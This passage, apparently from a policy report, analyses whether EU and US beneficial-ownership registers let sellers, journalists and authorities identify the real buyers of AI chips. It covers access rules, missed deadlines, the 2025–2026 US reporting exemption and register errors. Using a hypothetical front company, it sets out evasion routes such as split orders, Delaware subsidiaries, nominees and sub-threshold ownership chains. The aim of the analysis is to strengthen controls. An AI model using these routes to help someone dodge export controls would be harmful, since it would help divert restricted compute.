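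### What owners can learn about searches

A search does not alert the company, but the register logs everyone who accesses it under Article 12, and an owner can see the log by filing a data protection request. If the user was a journalist or a civil society organisation, the owner learns only the user's function or occupation. The register can conceal a foreign financial intelligence unit or criminal investigator for up to five years, and then for a year at a time if the foreign authority justifies each extension.

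A business partner has no such protection, so Martin Doyle could ask the register who had looked him up and receive the distributor's name. The limited answer given about journalists does more to protect the reporter's safety than to keep the investigation secret. It might still be enough to warn Doyle, because few reporters have any reason to look up a hosting company without staff.

### Missed deadlines

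The directive takes effect in stages. By 10 July 2025, member states had to give people with a legitimate interest some legal route to the registers. Two months later the Commission wrote to 11 of them for failing to transpose the rules fully, according to MLex's *Eleven EU states pressed to fully implement money-laundering rules* (2025). The detailed rules in Articles 11, 12, 13 and 15 were due by 10 July 2026, and most of the remaining provisions are due by 10 July 2027.

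On 25 September 2026 the Commission sent letters of formal notice, the first step in an infringement case, to 18 states over the detailed rules. Seven of them (Belgium, Croatia, Cyprus, Estonia, Germany, Greece and Poland) had also received letters the year before. The states had two months to reply, after which the Commission could issue a "reasoned opinion" (The Brussels Times, *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key*, 2026). The Commission could then refer the cases to the EU Court.

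These letters are an imperfect guide to how well access works. The Commission sent them to states that had not notified it of complete legislation, and some of those states, such as France and Luxembourg, already gave access to people with a legitimate interest. Ireland and Hungary, the two countries that refused Transparency International access in 2025, were not among the 18.

The reply period ended on 25 November. Abbott Pugh (2026), in *Two months on*, checked what each of the 18 had done since September. Austria had brought new rules into force. Greece had passed a law, but its access route was not yet running. Germany, Poland and the Netherlands had bills in parliament, Bulgaria had finished a public consultation, and Estonia had announced a change of plan. Abbott Pugh found no new step in the other 11. The Commission's next move was unknown when the reply period ended, and no reasoned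 opinion appears to have followed by early December.

#### Austria, Bulgaria and Estonia

Austria's rules took effect on 5 November 2026 and also cover earlier applications. Abbott Pugh reports that they include a binding period of 12 working days, decisions valid across the EU, and automated certificates. Austria was the only one of the 18 to go from a new law to working access within the two months.

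Bulgaria's commercial register still shows beneficial owners to everyone. *България затваря достъпа до действителните собственици на фирмите заради ЕС* (Соколова and Николов, 2026) reports that the government will end this by 17 December 2027. The cabinet's consultation page, *Проект на Закон за изменение и допълнение на Закона за мерките срещу* (Министерски съвет), describes a draft law with separate levels of access for authorities, obliged entities and people with a legitimate interest. One respondent, Martin Atanasov, objected that the draft goes from one extreme to the other. He suggested letting lawyers, notaries and private bailiffs search after identifying themselves with a personal number and an electronic signature.

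Estonia had planned to close its register to the public on time. The e-Business Register's *Change in access to beneficial ownership data from 10 July 2026* announced that only authorised users would be able to see owners, whether they searched by hand or through software. But Teige's *Estonia Misses EU Deadline on Company Ownership* (2026) reported that the Estonian cabinet acknowledged on 19 November that it had missed the July deadline, and that anyone could still search the register.

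At the end of 2026, the registers of the two countries that have yet to restrict access are more useful for checking a compute buyer than the register of the country that has complied. A distributor can look up an Estonian customer at once but may wait 12 working days for information on an Austrian one. It would be unwise to build a control regime on this open access, because both governments intend to restrict it and the 2026 Jautiva judgment makes open registers harder to defend.

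### Five applicants and one buyer

Suppose Calder Hosting were an Austrian company whose register entry correctly named Doyle as its owner. Five parties want that name: the European distributor selling the servers, a cloud provider from which Calder also wants to rent computing time, a journalist, an EU country's export-control authority, and a non-EU compute inspectorate that monitors compliance with an AI treaty. The table shows how the directive's text applies to each of them.

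| Applicant | Most likely ground | First answer | What Doyle can learn from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server seller | Prospective business partner | Within 12 working days | The seller's name |
| Cloud provider | Prospective business partner | Within 12 working days | The provider's name |
| Journalist | Media work connected with financial crime | Within 12 working days, or 7 with a certificate | That a journalist looked |
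| Export-control authority | Article 11, if it also implements EU sanctions or investigates predicate offences | Immediately | Nothing |
| Foreign compute inspectorate | None that clearly fits | Within 12 working days, probably a refusal | The inspectorate's name, if it gets in |

The server seller can prove its connection to Calder with the purchase order, but its motive may not qualify. Article 12 covers business partners who want to keep a deal clear of money laundering, its predicate offences or terrorist financing, while the seller mainly wants to know whether the servers will end up with Tarn Research. Article 12 covers that concern if national law treats illegal export as a predicate offence. Otherwise, a registrar could refuse access on the ground that the seller would use the data for another purpose. The seller might be refused if it wrote only "export compliance" on the form, but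 accepted if it also mentioned concern about the source of Calder's money. It could honestly raise that concern, since Calder has no staff and is about to spend millions of dollars.

The seller cannot easily avoid this by buying the information from a compliance database. Database companies that obtain register data under Article 12 may sell products containing it only to obliged entities and authorities, and selling servers does not ordinarily make a business an obliged entity.

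A wait of twelve working days is tolerable for hardware that takes weeks to deliver. It is a much bigger problem for the cloud provider, whose customers may expect to start within minutes. If the provider opened Calder's account while it waited, Calder would have more than two weeks of computing before the registrar had to reply. The provider may also have trouble rechecking Calder later, because the directive refers to someone "likely to enter into a transaction". That wording probably covers a contract renewal but may not cover a routine review of an existing customer.

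The journalist is in a stronger position than either company because she does not have to explain why she is interested in Calder. She must still show that her work is connected with fighting money laundering or the crimes behind it. A reporter who covers corruption will have no difficulty, but one who writes only about AI chips may, like the seller, qualify only if smuggling them counts as a predicate offence. It is also unclear what her certificate allows her to do. Transparency International reads the directive as giving approved journalists a right to search the registers directly, but Article 13 refers to registrars answering each later request within seven working days, which suggests that she would have to submit each request and wait.

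Article 11 does not name export-control authorities. An office that enforces an EU sanctions regulation, such as one banning chip sales to a particular country, should qualify as a sanctions authority. A customs service or prosecutor that investigates illegal exports as predicate offences should also qualify. An office that only issues export licences might have neither role, and would then have to ask another government office or apply case by case under Article 12. Member states had until 10 October 2026 to send the Commission their lists of competent authorities with access. A state that wanted its licensing office to use the register had good reason to give that office a qualifying role in national law before sending its list.

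The foreign inspectorate has the weakest claim. The directive gives access to foreign counterparts of the EU's anti-money-laundering authorities when they need data for their own anti-money-laundering work, which inspecting data centres is not. The inspectorate could apply case by case, but it would again have to show an interest in fighting financial crime, and a registrar might also conclude that the GDPR forbids sending the data abroad. Its realistic option is to ask an authority inside the EU to search the register on its behalf. Articles 11 to 13 do not settle whether that authority could pass on Doyle's name.

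### Searching by person and in bulk

All five applicants start with Calder's name, but an investigator often starts with a person. Estonia's register lets users search by company or by person, and Teige points out that a search by person can reveal that two apparently unrelated businesses have the same owner.

Doyle could take advantage of the lack of such a search. Instead of ordering 40 servers through Calder, he could set up 20 companies that each order two. Each company would have 16 chips, which is the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues if the chips are H100s. Twenty sellers could each apply to the register, receive Doyle's name and see nothing wrong with a small order from an unfamiliar businessman. A single search for Doyle would show that he controlled all 320 chips. But under Article 13 a seller has to show a connection with the specific company it asks about, so it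 cannot ask what else Doyle owns.

Journalists and civil society groups do not need that connection, which should make it easier for them to follow a person from company to company. Whether they can search by an owner's name will depend on how each country builds its search page. In the 2025 test, only France and Spain routinely gave approved users general access, while Finland and Lithuania offered it under a contract. Most other countries decided case by case, and their registrars wanted the company's name in advance, which a reporter who knew only Doyle's name could not have given.

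An analyst with a full copy of a register could look for people who supposedly own hundreds of companies, which would suggest that they are nominees like Anna Reid. The analyst could also match the register against a list of chip buyers to see which of them had an owner in common. Neither check can be done from a single entry. Even before the ruling, many countries let outsiders download entries only one by one, so the loss is greatest where the full register was available.

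The obstacle is more legal than technical. Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) notes that states must hold the data in machine-readable form, so registrars should be able to run such comparisons. In Jautiva, the Court of Justice of the European Union criticised bulk downloads by unidentified users. That does not rule out a government giving bulk data to named researchers or officials under strict conditions, but nothing in Articles 11 to 13 expressly requires it to.

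Anti-money-laundering authorities are the most likely to be able to search across a whole register, because their access is direct and unfiltered, but they do not normally hold records of who buys AI chips. Sellers and export-control offices have those records but may be able to check owners only one company at a time, if at all. To find 20 small orders from companies with the same owner, a government would have to give one body both the sales records and the right to search the register by person.

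## Which companies must report in the United States, from the 2021 Act to the 2026 exemption

The US dispute is over which companies must report their owners, whereas companies in the EU still have to report and the dispute there is over who may read the entries. The public has never had access to the US reports. The Corporate Transparency Act covered about 32 million companies when reporting began in 2024. Since March 2025 it has covered only about 20,000, all formed abroad, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. The Treasury used a power in the Act to exempt every company formed in the United States; Congress has not repealed the Act. Twenty states and the District of Columbia are asking a court to undo the exemption.

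### Who had to report

The Act originally applied to domestic and foreign reporting companies. A domestic reporting company was a corporation, limited liability company (LLC) or similar entity created by filing a document with a state or tribal office. A foreign reporting company was one formed under another country's law and registered to do business in a US state or tribal jurisdiction. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) gives both definitions. From the start, the Act did not cover foreign companies that traded with Americans without registering to do business in the US.

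Congress exempted 23 kinds of company from reporting. Regulators already supervised many of these, such as banks, insurers and listed companies. Another exemption covered large operating companies, meaning those with more than 20 full-time US employees, more than $5 million in US sales and a physical US office. The Act targeted small companies because shell companies tend to have few employees (Fortune, 2022).

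That choice left a gap for compute purchases even before the reversal. An American version of Calder Hosting with no staff would have had to report its owners to FinCEN. A real hosting company with 30 employees and $10 million in sales would have been exempt, even if it took one order for Tarn Research alongside its usual business.

Two of the exemptions restricted foreign ownership. An inactive company was exempt only if no foreign person owned any part of it, directly or indirectly. A company that assisted a tax-exempt organisation was exempt only if all its owners were US citizens or permanent residents.

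### What companies filed

A reporting company gave its legal and trade names, its address, the place where it was formed and its taxpayer number. For each beneficial owner, it gave a full name, date of birth and address, along with the number and an image of an identity document such as a passport or driving licence.

Companies created or registered from 2024 onwards also had to name their "company applicants", meaning the person who filed the papers and, if different, the person who directed the filing. This could have helped detect a buyer who splits an order among 20 small companies, because the same formation agent might have appeared as applicant for all 20 even if each had a different nominee shareholder.

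Companies that existed before 2024 had until 1 January 2025 to file. Those formed during 2024 had 90 days, and those formed later had 30. A new shell company could therefore order servers, and perhaps receive them, before its first report was due.

FinCEN expected an initial report to take 90 minutes for a company with a simple ownership structure and 650 minutes for one with a complex structure. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online advertising, gives the corresponding costs as $82.06 and $2,592.67.

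Figures for how many reports FinCEN received are harder to find than its forecasts. FinCEN estimated from 2024 data that companies had already borne about 40% of the expected first-year costs. If every company had the same costs, that would mean roughly 13 million reports. This estimate is rough because companies with complicated structures had higher costs and may have filed earlier or later than the rest.

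### Who could see the database

Congress classed the ownership information as confidential and barred officials from disclosing it except as the Act allowed (*Boyle v. Bessent*, U.S. District Court for the District of Maine). Federal agencies could use it for national security, intelligence and law enforcement. State and local police needed a court's authorisation, banks needed their customer's consent, and foreign investigators had to go through a federal agency.

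American chip distributors, cloud providers and journalists had no right to search the database. This always made the American register less useful to sellers than the European ones, where a prospective business partner can apply for access. A federal export-enforcement agent would probably have qualified, because investigating illegal exports is law enforcement. A foreign treaty inspector would have needed an American agency to make the request.

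Officials could still have used a register of this kind to support compute controls by doing the checks themselves. A distributor could have sent them Calder's name, and they could have looked up its owner without telling the distributor what they found. But the search would have worked only if Calder had filed an entry, and companies formed in the United States have not had to file one since March 2025.

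### The injunctions of 2024 and 2025

Small businesses challenged the Act in several courts. On 1 March 2024, Judge Liles Burke in Alabama ruled that Congress had exceeded its powers in passing it, according to Fortune (2024). The National Small Business Association had brought the case, and Burke's order protected only the parties to it, so everyone else still had to file.

Two orders from Texas then halted reporting nationwide. On 3 December 2024, four weeks before the deadline for most companies, a federal court in Sherman ruled in *Texas Top Cop Shop* that the government could not enforce the Act. On 7 January 2025, a court in Tyler suspended the reporting rule in *Smith v United States Department of the Treasury*. The opinion (Kernodle, 2025) opens by describing a law that makes millions of private entities disclose sensitive personal information.

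The Supreme Court suspended the Sherman order on 23 January, but the Tyler order still excused companies from filing until Kernodle paused it on 18 February. FinCEN then gave an estimated 32 million entities until 21 March to report, according to Law360's *Smith et al v. United States Department of The Treasury et al*.

Other judges had sided with the government, including the federal court in Maine, which upheld the Act in February 2025. By the end of that month, no nationwide order prevented FinCEN from enforcing the reporting requirement. The courts had delayed reporting by less than three months, and the Treasury then ended it.

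### The Treasury's exemption

On 2 March 2025, 19 days before the new deadline, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Act against US citizens, domestic companies or their owners. On 26 March, FinCEN changed the regulation itself through an interim final rule, which takes effect before public comment. The rule removed domestic companies from the definition of a reporting company. Foreign companies still had to report their owners, except those who were "US persons", a term that includes US citizens and residents.

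Agencies normally have to consult the public before they change a rule. FinCEN did not, and one reason it gave was that it could not have collected and reviewed comments before the 21 March deadline. This is not very persuasive, because FinCEN had set that deadline itself five weeks earlier. FinCEN also said the Act let it postpone the deadline for most companies until 1 January 2026, so it could have done that and asked for comments in the meantime.

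FinCEN promised a final rule within the year but took more than 500 days, according to Venable's *FinCEN Finalizes a "Permanent" Corporate Transparency Act Rule* (2026). The rule came into force on 14 August 2026. It kept the 2025 exemptions and added some smaller ones. Foreign companies no longer have to name US persons who handled their registration. US persons who hold a FinCEN identifier, a number FinCEN issues to people who have given it their details, no longer have to keep those details up to date.

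Major rules must normally wait 60 days before they take effect. FinCEN claimed a good-cause exception for the final rule, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2026) that the exception did not apply. This made little practical difference because domestic companies were already exempt under the interim rule, and the 60 days from publication ended on 13 October.

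### Treasury's statutory authority and reasons

The power to exempt domestic companies comes from the clause after the Act's 23 listed exemptions. The Treasury Secretary may exempt any further "entity or class of entities" by regulation if the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agree in writing. The Treasury Secretary must determine that reports from those entities would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" to national security, intelligence and law enforcement agencies in dealing with money laundering, terrorist financing, proliferation finance, serious tax fraud or other crimes.

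To exempt US owners of foreign companies, the Treasury relied on an older and looser provision in the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering. The provision lets the Treasury Secretary make "appropriate" exemptions from that law's requirements.

FinCEN justified the domestic exemption mainly by its cost savings. In 2022 it had estimated that companies would spend $21.7 billion on labour for initial reports in the first year. It now said that most of the companies affected were small businesses and that the vast majority of those were legitimate. The administration that took office in January 2025 had ordered agencies to reduce the cost of regulation, so the Treasury Secretary had weighed the costs and benefits again. In the final rule, the Treasury went further and conceded that it had been "inadequately appreciative of business burden" and had taken "an unnecessarily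 broad approach", according to passages quoted by Venable.

PPC Land reports estimated savings of about $9 billion a year, or a little over $280 for each of the 32 million companies. That average is well above the $85.14 that FinCEN gave as the cost of a first report for most companies, because it also includes complex companies and the work of keeping reports up to date.

FinCEN also acknowledged risks. The Treasury's 2022 risk assessments had called the lack of timely ownership information a key weakness in American defences against money laundering. FinCEN replied that banks must still ask companies who owns them when the companies open an account. It admitted that it had not yet done the quantitative analysis needed to value the lost information, and that its estimates were partly speculative.

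The Treasury kept the reporting requirement for foreign companies because it considered them more dangerous and because their filing costs fall less on Americans. FinCEN cited a FATF study of concealed ownership in which most cases involving shell companies included a company in a foreign jurisdiction. The study supports close scrutiny of cross-border structures. It gives weaker support to the Treasury's distinction between foreign and domestic companies, because a cross-border structure can easily include a Delaware company, and a foreign shell company that never registers in a US state has never had to report.

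### Objections to the exemption

The simplest legal objection is that the exemption leaves too little of the reporting requirement in place. *What Fresh Hell Can This Be?*, in the legal magazine Business Law Today, sets out several ways to make this argument. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it. The Act's 23 exemptions each describe a limited type of company, so on this reading the final clause lets the Secretary exempt another limited type, but not every company in the country. Courts may also require clear authority from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic or political importance.

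The Treasury's best reply is that the clause sets no upper limit on the size of a "class of entities", although Congress could have included one. Congress also told the Treasury to keep the burden on companies low.

The condition that the reports not be "highly useful" is harder for the Treasury to meet. Congress found in the Act that national security, intelligence and law enforcement agencies needed the information. It applied the reporting duty mainly to domestic companies, so it evidently thought their reports would be useful. FinCEN's point that most small businesses are honest does not show otherwise, because nearly all the entries in any ownership register concern honest people, and investigators use it to find the few who are not. The cost of reporting is relevant to the public interest condition, but the Secretary had to satisfy both conditions.

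The exemption also fits poorly with the original Act's stricter treatment of foreign owners. FinCEN cited the two exemptions that exclude foreign-owned companies as evidence that Congress worried about foreign ownership and control. That is a fair reading, but the 2026 exemption depends on where a company was formed rather than who owns it. An active Delaware company owned entirely by foreigners is now exempt, whereas under the original Act an inactive Delaware company with a small foreign shareholder did not qualify for the inactive-company exemption.

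CREW (2025), an anti-corruption group, told FinCEN that the interim rule creating the exemption weakened law enforcement and undermined protections that Congress had required. Senators Whitehouse, a Democrat, and Grassley, a Republican, asked the Treasury Secretary how the change was consistent with the Act. The FACT Coalition, which campaigns for corporate transparency, reported in September 2026 that law enforcement groups had also condemned the final rule.

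The National Small Business Association wanted the Act struck down, but it also objected to how the government had narrowed it. After the interim rule, the association told an appeals court that the executive "is not free to amend a statute mid-litigation", in a brief quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Corporate Transparency Act Rollback Jostles Legal Fights*. It was concerned that the government had begun to defend the Act by pointing to the foreign companies still covered.

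### A Delaware company and a Singapore company

Suppose Martin Doyle, a foreign citizen living abroad, sets up the buyer in Delaware as Calder Hosting LLC. Suppose also that he owns the whole company in his own name, without a nominee, so that we can consider whether Calder must report separately from whether it would report truthfully. Calder then orders the 40 servers.

Under the original rule, Calder would have had 30 days from its formation to give FinCEN Doyle's name, date of birth, address and passport details. It now files nothing, because it was formed by a filing in Delaware and is therefore a domestic company, even though its owner is foreign. Bisanz and colleagues state that the exemption applies to domestic entities whatever their size, structure or ownership. Doyle does not have to file a report either, because the duty was always the company's.

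Now suppose that Doyle forms the buyer, Calder, in Singapore and registers it with California's Secretary of State. Unless another exemption applies, Calder is a foreign reporting company and must file within 30 days of registering. Its report includes its name, US address, country of formation and tax number. If Doyle owns 60% and Carol Webb owns 40%, both are beneficial owners under the 25% test, but Calder reports only Doyle because Webb is a US citizen.

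If Webb owned all of Calder and nobody else controlled it, Calder would still have to file a report, but the report would name no owner. Morrison Foerster confirms that a foreign company with only American owners must file its company details. An American willing to own a Singapore company and buy chips on Tarn's behalf could therefore keep every name out of the database without making a false statement to FinCEN.

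Doyle could also avoid the remaining reporting duty by having his Singapore company form a Delaware subsidiary to place the order, instead of registering in California itself. The subsidiary would be exempt because it is domestic, and the parent would be outside the Act because it had not registered.

| Company that orders the servers | Owner | Report under the original rule | Report now |
|---|---|---|---|
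| Delaware company | Doyle | Company details and Doyle | None |
| Delaware subsidiary of an unregistered Singapore company | Doyle, through the parent | Company details and Doyle | None |
| Singapore company registered in California | Doyle | Company details and Doyle | Company details and Doyle |
| Singapore company registered in California | Doyle 60%, Webb 40% | Company details and both owners | Company details and Doyle |
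| Singapore company registered in California | Webb | Company details and Webb | Company details only |
| Singapore company not registered in any state | Doyle | None | None |

The companies that must still report are therefore mostly foreign companies whose owners had some reason to register them in a state instead of forming an American company. A genuine foreign business may have many reasons, such as contracts, licences or staff in its existing company, but a shell company created to buy chips has few. FinCEN expects an average of 11,667 companies to file each year, and deliberate front buyers are probably rare among them.

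### Deleting what companies had already filed

The interim rule did not settle what would happen to reports that domestic companies had already filed. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced that FinCEN would delete information about anyone it reasonably believed to be a US person, for example because the record was linked to a US passport or driving licence.

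The planned deletion is wider than that announcement might suggest. Morrison Foerster describes a one-time process to remove, as far as practicable, everything that companies would not have had to file if the final rule had applied from the start, including information associated with domestic companies. If Doyle's Delaware company had filed an honest report in 2024, the deletion would probably cover his entry, even though he is a foreigner.

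FinCEN plans to make the deletions in a single sweep of the database and will post a notice on its website when it has finished. It will coordinate with the National Archives on federal record-keeping rules, according to Fox Rothschild's *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting*. Owners do not need to request deletion, and FinCEN will not confirm individual deletions.

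Sources differ on when FinCEN will finish deleting the data. The states suing the Treasury say it will do so by February 2027. KPMG's *CTA Beneficial Ownership Information (BOI) Reporting* describes 10 February 2027, 180 days after the rule's publication, as a cut-off for filings. FinCEN will not remove US persons' details from reports it receives after that day. PPC Land found no published completion date when FinCEN announced the rule. The deletion could therefore finish before or after February 2027, and FinCEN had apparently not announced its completion by early December 2026.

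The old reports are the only broad federal record of who owned American companies in 2024 and early 2025, when chip exports were already under licence controls. A later government could order companies to report again, but it could not get a new report from a company that had diverted a shipment and then dissolved.

### Lawsuits over the Act and the exemption

Small-business groups have argued in one set of lawsuits that Congress had no power to require the reports. In another set, the states argue that the Treasury lacks the authority to stop requiring them.

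In December 2025, the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit reversed Judge Burke's Alabama decision. It held that the Act falls within Congress's power over interstate commerce and does not violate the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. Both holdings concern the Act as written, so a particular company could still argue that applying the Act to it would be unconstitutional.

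The losing small-business association asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, as did the plaintiffs in *Texas Top Cop Shop*. A coalition of 25 states supported them. The association wanted a ruling to stop future administrations from reviving the duty for domestic companies, according to Law360's *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told*. The government urged the justices to refuse because its new rule might have removed the association's grounds for complaint, according to MLex's *New rule may render Corporate Transparency Act case moot*.

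The Supreme Court declined to hear both cases on 5 October 2026, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*. The refusal leaves the Eleventh Circuit's decision in place but does not endorse the Act. The *Smith* case was still on hold in March 2026, when the Texas judge declined to restart it. The "permanent" exemption has no expiry date, but no court order currently prevents a future Treasury from bringing domestic companies back into the scheme through a new regulation.

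Twenty states and the District of Columbia, represented by 21 attorneys general, filed *Oregon v. Bessent* (No. 6:26-cv-02359) in the federal court in Oregon on 27 October 2026. Some reports miscount the plaintiffs, including the Reuters story *Trump administration sued over rollback of corporate ownership reporting rules* (Singh, 2026), which lists 21 states plus the District. Oregon and Illinois lead the group, which includes Delaware and Nevada, two popular places to form companies.

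The states contend that the Treasury has exempted more than 99.9% of the companies that originally had to report. The published estimates support this figure. If 20,000 of the original 32 million companies must still report, about 99.94% are exempt.

According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026), the states not only dispute the wording of the exemption clause but also accuse FinCEN of skipping required steps, failing to give a reasonable explanation and not properly consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. They also claim that the executive has breached its constitutional duty to carry out the laws. The states also argue that the deletion would violate federal record-keeping rules (Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*).

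The Treasury's defence will probably rest on the Secretary's express power to exempt classes of companies and on the written agreement of the other two departments, which FinCEN recorded in the interim rule. The states have a strong argument that Congress did not expect one exemption to cover nearly every company subject to the Act, but they must also persuade a judge that the exemption clause has an implied limit.

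The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026) notes that the states want the court to annul both rules and stop the planned purge. Stopping the purge is more urgent, because a judgment in 2028 could restore the duty to report but not the deleted entries. As of early December 2026, the court appears to have issued no order in the case.

Even if the states win, companies might not report quickly. If the court annulled both rules, the original regulation would presumably apply again, and millions of companies would be late in reporting. But on 2 March 2025, more than three weeks before it changed the regulation, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Act against domestic companies. The court could annul the rules and still leave the Treasury wide discretion over whom to penalise. A company like Calder would then be legally required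 to name Doyle but have little reason to fear a penalty if it didn't.

### New York's narrower law

New York's LLC Transparency Act, in force since 1 January 2026, fills very little of the gap in federal reporting. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, it covers LLCs formed in another country and registered to do business in New York. The act uses the federal definition of a reporting company, so when the Treasury narrowed that definition, it narrowed New York's law as well.

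Doyle's Delaware LLC would therefore not have to report to New York, even if it registered there and rented an office in Manhattan. New York's law does not cover corporations, wherever they were formed. The state could write its own definition to cover American LLCs that operate there, but a front buyer could still use an address in another state. Delaware is better placed to close the gap for companies formed under its own law, because it could in principle ask for their owners' names when they form.

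## Whether the recorded owner is the real owner

Even when a company has to report its owner and an investigator can read the report, the name in it can be wrong or useless. Suppose Calder Hosting is an English company again, with Anna Reid holding the shares for Martin Doyle and the servers going to Tarn Research. Calder's entry could fail in four ways.

| Failure | What the entry shows | Why it does not lead to Doyle |
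|---|---|---|
| Missing | No owner | Calder never filed, or claimed that nobody meets the legal tests |
| Mistaken | "Martin Doyel", with the wrong birth year | Someone mistyped the details, so a search for Doyle finds nothing |
| False | Anna Reid | Calder's officers reported the nominee as the beneficial owner |
| True but uninformative | A professional trustee, or nobody because Doyle's stake is too small | The law asks for no more, or Calder can argue that it doesn't |

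Tarn could also avoid using a nominee by paying Reid to own Calder outright. Reid would keep the profits and resell the servers to Tarn. The register would then correctly list Reid as the real owner, but nothing in it would identify Tarn as the end user.

### Small and indirect stakes

Doyle could lawfully keep his name out of the register by holding a small stake through other companies. Suppose he owns 60% of Alder Ltd, Alder owns 60% of Birch Ltd, and Birch owns 60% of Calder. Under the multiplication rule in Better Regulation's text of Article 52, his stake in Calder is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%, below the 25% threshold. Yet the 60% owner can outvote everyone else at each company, so Doyle controls all three and decides what Calder buys.

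The control test is meant for cases like this. Under Article 53, in the Official Journal of the European Union, a holding of 50% plus one of the shares or votes counts as control, and the same test applies at each level down the chain. Calder would therefore have to name Doyle under the new EU rules, even though his multiplied stake is too small.

| Doyle's share of Alder | Alder's share of Birch | Birch's share of Calder | Doyle's stake in Calder | Must Calder name him under the new EU rules? |
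|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 21.6% | Yes, because he controls every level |
| 40% | 100% | 100% | 40% | Yes, because his stake exceeds 25% |
| 24% | 100% | 100% | 24% | Only if he has control by some other means |

Countries have not always done this calculation in the same way. Material from the EBA, the EU's banking authority, distinguishes the multiplication test from a "rolling" test that follows a chain link by link. According to Deloitte Legal, German practice under the older rules required a majority at each level and did not allow multiplication. The 40% owner in the middle row would not count under that approach, so an honest company could report different owners in two countries.

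The European Union's *Article 54 Coexistence of ownership interest and control in the ownership structure* (2024) also covers chains that mix control with a smaller stake. A person who controls a company with a direct ownership interest in the buyer can count as the buyer's beneficial owner. If Doyle owned 60% of Alder and Alder owned 30% of Calder, he would count because he controls Alder, even though multiplying the two stakes gives him only 18% of Calder. He would also count if he owned 40% of Alder and Alder owned 60% of Calder. Multiplying those stakes gives him only 24%, but he owns at least 25% of a company that controls Calder.

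Doyle's best option is the arrangement in the bottom row of the table, combined with a private promise from Alder's other shareholders to vote as he says. That promise gives him control, so Calder ought to name him, but an outsider couldn't tell he has control without learning of the promise. *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register* (Jofre and Knobel, 2025) reports the Tax Justice Network's objection that influence is often impractical to assess without a company's internal documents. The network wants companies to name everyone with even one share. Critics say this would cost too much, but the network replies that a company must already trace all its holders to check whether anyone's direct and indirect stakes total 25%.

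In the British register, 56% of shareholding and voting interests are in the top band of 75% or more, which suggests that a lower threshold would add few names at most companies. A lower threshold would catch Doyle if he held 24% under his own name, but not if five nominees each held 20% for him, because the register would list only the nominees.

### Missing and impossible entries

Jofre and Knobel analysed a copy of the whole British register from June 2024, leaving out dissolved companies and former owners. It covered 6.1 million companies and other entities. About 1.2 million of them, or 20%, listed no individual owner, and 93% of those had no ownership record at all.

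Some of these companies failed to file, but others may have had nobody above the threshold, so that figure doesn't measure lawbreaking. Many countries require a company with nobody above the threshold to name a senior manager instead, but Britain does not. If Calder had no entry, an investigator could not tell from that alone whether it had broken the law. The other 86,468 entities without an individual owner named only other companies, in one case 18 of them. British law allows this if those companies report owners of their own.

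Some entries were plainly wrong. One property management company had 41 people recorded as each holding between 25% and 50% of the votes, which adds up to more than 1,000%. Jofre and Knobel checked the live register by hand and found the same figures. Simple software could flag an entry like that.

A plausible lie is much harder to spot. The most common pattern in the British register is for one person to hold the shares and the votes and have the power to appoint the board. If Calder reported Reid as its sole owner, its entry would look like those of millions of honest small businesses. Jofre and Knobel acknowledge that standard checks mostly find errors within a single company's records and can miss a falsehood that several companies report consistently.

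Comparing entries across the register exposes some nominees. One person, whom earlier investigations had linked to an agent that sells ready-made companies, appeared as the owner of 1,296 entities. The next four had between 654 and 1,064 each. Jofre and Knobel do not allege wrongdoing, but they suggest that people with more than 20 or 100 entities are probably managers or nominees. This method misses nominees who have never owned another company, and a buyer with $10 million to spend on servers can afford to hire one.

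A registrar can also compare the ownership register with the list of shareholders. Open Ownership did this in *Leveraging shareholder data for beneficial ownership transparency*, using records from February 2026 for Estonia and Zambia, the two countries for which it could get suitable data. In Estonia, 15,849 people, about 7% of individual shareholders, held more than 25% of a company but did not appear in the ownership register. Open Ownership could not tell how many had broken the rules, because late filing and exemptions could also explain the gap. In Zambia, fewer than a fifth of the 555,809 companies in the shareholder register had an ownership entry.

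In the Estonian data, about 9% of the entities studied had only domestic shareholders but at least one foreign beneficial owner, who appeared in the ownership register but would not have appeared in the shareholder list. For Calder, however, comparing the two would reveal no discrepancy, because Reid's name would be in both.

### Global Shell Games

Most of these studies start with entries that companies have already filed. Findley, Nielson and Sharman studied an earlier step in *Global Shell Games*. Around 2011, they tested whether the agents who sell shell companies ask customers who they are. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents the agent needed.

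The researchers assigned different versions of the email at random. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Other versions pointed to corruption or terrorist financing, mentioned penalties for breaking the rules, or offered extra money for confidentiality. Two people separately classified each reply, and counted an agent as fully compliant only if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID.

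Of the agents who replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none. A customer had to approach about 12 agents on average in the international sample, or 11 in the separate American one, before one offered an anonymous company. The table shows the international results as shares of all emails sent, including those that got no reply.

| Version of the email | Emails sent | Agent wanted certified identification | Agent wanted none | No reply |
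|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,118 | 18.9% | 8.7% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 15.2% | 8.9% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 15.3% | 5.4% | 58.1% |
| Mention of penalties | 383 | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
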